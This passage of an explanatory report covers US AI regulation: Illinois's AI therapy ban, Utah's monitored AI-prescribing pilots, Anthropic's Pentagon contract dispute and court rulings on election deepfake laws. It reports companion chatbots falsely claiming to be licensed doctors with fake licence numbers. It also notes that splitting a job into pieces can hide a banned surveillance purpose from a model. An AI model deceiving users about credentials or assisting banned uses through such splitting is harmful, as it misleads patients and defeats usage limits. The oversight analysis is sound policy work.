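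Enforcement depends on those complaints. The state's licensing department (IDFPR, 2025) can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, fine offenders up to $10,000 for each one. Its head, Mario Treto, declined to discuss examples and said he would go by "the letter of the law", according to the Daily Herald. The Act doesn't say how to count violations, so the maximum fine for a thousand conversations could be $10,000 or $10 million. No fine appears to be public so far.

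Illinois has also pursued a chatbot company without relying on the therapy ban. Characters on Character.AI presented themselves as psychologists and therapists, and Illinois was one of several states that investigated the company after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the investigators found possible violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Their work began before the ban existed.

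Pennsylvania took a content-based approach in May 2026, when it sued Character.AI because its characters claimed to hold medical licences. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, then tested other companion sites for the news organisation Spotlight PA. Characters on five of them also claimed to be doctors and gave false licence numbers. The lawsuit evidently hadn't led these companies to fix their products, but the violation was very easy to prove because anyone can look up a licence number. However, a rule against false licence claims doesn't cover a chatbot that admits to being software and gives dangerous advice.

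Other states have nonetheless followed Illinois. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also lists Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont.

### Utah lets an AI treat acne

Utah's legislature chose disclosure, advertising and privacy rules for mental health chatbots instead of a ban. For prescriptions, it let companies test products that would otherwise break the law. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can suspend a rule for one company for a limited time. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

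In October 2026 the state approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. It can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes three stages of review:

1. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out.
2. From there to the 500th patient, a physician reviews each decision afterwards.
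3. After that, a physician checks a sample every week.

Nolla's contract with the state, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), runs for twelve months from the day patients can use the service. Nolla may offer only what its approved proposal describes. It can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm, may not sell patients' data, and has to share data with the state and its auditors. Utah has in effect made a narrow, monitored exception to a category ban, and a company without such an agreement is still subject to the ordinary ban on practising medicine without a licence.

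The number of cases physicians review limits how small a risk the state can detect. If they see no dangerous mistake in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%. After 500 cases without one, that upper limit falls to 0.6%. A mistake that harms one patient in 1,000 would have about a 61% chance of not appearing in those 500 cases. That uncertainty may be acceptable for acne creams, but it would not be for a drug that can stop someone's heart.

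The weekly sample is better at catching a system that gets worse. If a physician reads 50 cases a week and an update causes mistakes in 2% of all cases, the chance of at least one mistake appearing in the sample is about 64% in the first week and 98% within four weeks. But by then, the patients outside the sample already have their prescriptions.

An earlier pilot in Utah led to a dispute over this kind of risk. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used AI to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes. Physicians review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and about 10% of later ones at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board urged the office to suspend the pilot, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. The consumer group Public Citizen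 added in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal is more than a formality, because the patient may have new side effects, overdue blood tests or a second drug that interacts with the first.

The state refused, and in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a physician was still approving every renewal, that the AI had to pass difficult cases to a physician, and that they could change or cancel the pilot at any time. They also offered to show the board how often the AI and the physicians agreed. This was a fair answer for the first phase, but it didn't address the board's worry about later phases, when the AI acts first.

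Agreement with a physician is also an imperfect measure. A reviewer who has approved fifty sensible prescriptions in a row may stop reading closely, and she sees only what the AI asked the patient. Neither pilot has a comparison group of similar patients who saw a doctor in the usual way. Without one, a 2% disagreement rate would be hard to interpret, because two doctors might disagree more often than that.

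Even so, Utah will learn far more than Illinois. Utah officials get monthly reports from Doctronic on a known set of cases, good and bad, while Illinois officials get only complaints. A user whom a chatbot harmed might complain, but a user it helped has no reason to, and someone who went without therapy because Ash had left is unlikely to report that to a licensing department. After five years, Illinois could know of a few bad products and still not know whether its ban had improved anyone's mental health.

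This doesn't make the Illinois ban a mistake. A short list of creams gives a reviewer something definite to approve, whereas a course of therapy is thousands of sentences, and the worst outcome, suicide, is too rare to show up among 500 patients. A pilot of AI therapy would need many more patients and much closer supervision. But Illinois could have allowed for one in its law, which would have given it a way to find out whether the ban was still needed.

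The Illinois ban may also face a constitutional problem. Rinehart pointed to *Chiles v. Salazar*, in which a counsellor challenged a Colorado law against talk therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with her in March 2026 because the law let her express one view on the subject and not the other. Illinois takes no side on what a therapist may say, so its ban is easier to defend, but a chatbot company could still argue that the state is requiring a license for conversation.

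### A contract with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million, and Claude later ran on classified networks. Anthropic's terms included two use-domain bans, one on the mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person involved in the decision. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts, and in February he gave Anthropic a deadline to accept that wording.

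The department objected to a private company having a say in how the armed forces use AI. It argued that officers in the middle of an operation should not have to call a supplier to ask whether a use is permitted, and that in a democracy elected officials and the law determine how the armed forces behave. It said it did not want to spy on Americans en masse, which it considered illegal anyway, or to take people out of decisions about weapons.

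Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused. He argued that the law had fallen behind the technology. An American agency can buy records of people's movements and browsing without a warrant, and a model can now combine millions of those records into a profile of nearly anyone. He made a narrower claim about weapons, that today's models are not reliable enough to be trusted without a person, and offered to work on improving them.

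If the department had no plans for either use, the clauses would hardly have restricted it, and the dispute was over who decides which uses are allowed. If it thought it might need one of them later, Anthropic had reason to insist on the clauses. Both positions are coherent. The department could easily have ended the contract and bought from someone else.

On 27 February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave some agencies six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Defense Department. OpenAI accepted lawful use as the general standard but described limits on surveillance and weapons that sounded much like Anthropic's. A few days later, it added clearer wording on the surveillance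 of Americans.

Anthropic sued in two courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case. After those rulings, the department could keep Anthropic out of its own contracts, but other agencies could continue using Claude. Neither ruling was a final judgment or addressed whether the two clauses were wise.

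A court also could not easily have told whether anyone was following the restrictions. Suppose an analyst gives Claude 10,000 phone records and asks which phones were near a certain address on three evenings. The analyst may be looking for a hostage, or for people who attended a protest. The records contain numbers and coordinates but no names or nationalities, and on a classified network Anthropic's staff don't see them. Another contractor's software may also have split the job into pieces, so the model never receives the whole question.

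A supplier has a few partial remedies. It can train the model to refuse when the text makes a banned purpose plain, but often the text won't. It can also run the model only in its own data centres. That makes it hard to build the model into a drone that has to work without a connection, though the model can still draw up a list of targets in advance. OpenAI's agreement includes this kind of hosting and a role for OpenAI staff with security clearance. Cleared staff have access to far more information than a classifier does, but they can discuss it with hardly anyone, and they see only the deployments they work on.

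An inspector general, or an auditor with clearance whom both sides accept, could check compliance by reading a random sample of the logs and reporting only whether it contained a forbidden use. But if one task in 10,000 were forbidden surveillance, a sample of 1,000 tasks would miss it about nine times out of ten. The auditor would do better to look first at the units that hold data on Americans.

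A contractual ban still has some effect when nobody can check compliance. Government lawyers read contracts, and an official who knows that a use is forbidden has to order a breach or find another tool. If the forbidden use becomes public, the supplier has grounds to end the contract. Like self-declaration by advertisers, such a ban works better on organisations that worry about breaking their word. But when several companies sell comparable models, a government department can replace its supplier, so a ban in one contract mostly determines whose model the department uses.

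### Election deepfakes in court

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, posted a mock campaign ad in which Kamala Harris, speaking in an AI copy of her voice, called herself the ultimate diversity hire. Elon Musk shared it. Governor Gavin Newsom of California thought such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws on election deepfakes. Kohls sued the same day in *Kohls v. Bonta*.

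The first law was a fairly careful content-based rule. Starting 120 days before an election, it banned people from distributing materially deceptive AI content about candidates, election officials or voting machines, but only if they knew the content was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. The content also had to be likely to cause harm, for instance to a candidate's reputation or chances of winning. The law allowed parody if it was labeled.

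Judge John Mendez blocked nearly all of the law in October 2024 and issued a final ruling against it in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny because the law regulated speech based on its content. He accepted that California had a serious interest in honest elections, but found that it had less restrictive ways to protect them, such as existing law on defamation and fraud and, above all, replies from candidates and their supporters. The required label was also a problem because it had to be as large as the biggest text in the video. On Kohls's video, it would have filled the screen and left no room for the joke.

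The second law required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content after a complaint. Mendez struck it down for a different reason. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what their users post, and a state can't override that protection.

A narrower law in Minnesota has lasted longer. It covers only deepfakes so realistic that a reasonable person would believe them, made without the subject's consent and meant to hurt a candidate or influence an election. Kohls challenged this law too. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to block it, because he labelled his videos as parody and so had no real reason to fear prosecution. The judge also found that a state legislator who sued with him had waited too long to ask for urgent relief. An appeals court agreed. Neither court decided whether the law was constitutional, so it is unclear how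 the law would fare if challenged by someone whose fake was meant to fool people. A court struck down Hawaii's law in January 2026, after a challenge by the satirical website The Babylon Bee.

Most of the states with such laws chose disclosure rules, which are a lighter burden than a ban. Mendez left in place a small part of California's law that required a spoken disclosure in audio messages. But judges also treat a required label as compelled speech, and a long label can ruin a short ad.

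A rule aimed only at deliberate deception can fail partly because American law protects many lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, and most of the justices rejected the idea that a statement loses protection merely by being false. The government usually has to point to some further harm, as it does with fraud or defamation. Judges are especially wary of rules against political lies, because the officials who decide what is deceptive may be running for office themselves.

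Narrowing a law can make it harder to defend. A ban limited to elections, to candidates and to the last 120 days before a vote spares a lot of harmless speech, but it also singles out a subject, which triggers strict scrutiny. A general law against fraud avoids much of that difficulty but wouldn't cover most political fakes. A ban on false statements about when and how to vote is the easiest to defend, because no candidate has an honest interest in getting those facts wrong, and the Court seemed to accept such a ban in *Mansky*.

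OpenAI's rule against campaign messages covers far more speech than California's law did, and most of that speech is truthful. A campaign that challenged the rule under the First Amendment would almost certainly lose, because the amendment restricts governments, not private companies. OpenAI may also have First Amendment rights. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court reasoned that a platform expresses itself when it chooses which posts to show in its feed, so a state that ordered a platform to carry Kohls's video could violate the First Amendment. It is less certain that a chatbot's refusals count as expression in the same way.

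There is a practical reason to hold governments to the stricter standard. When a company refused Kohls, he could take his script to another or run an open model at home, but neither would get him out of a California court order. The difference shrinks if a few companies come to supply nearly all the good models and ban the same things. It disappears if officials pressure a company to adopt a ban that they could not pass themselves. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private firms into suppressing speech for them. Such pressure is hard to prove, since it may have consisted of one phone call.
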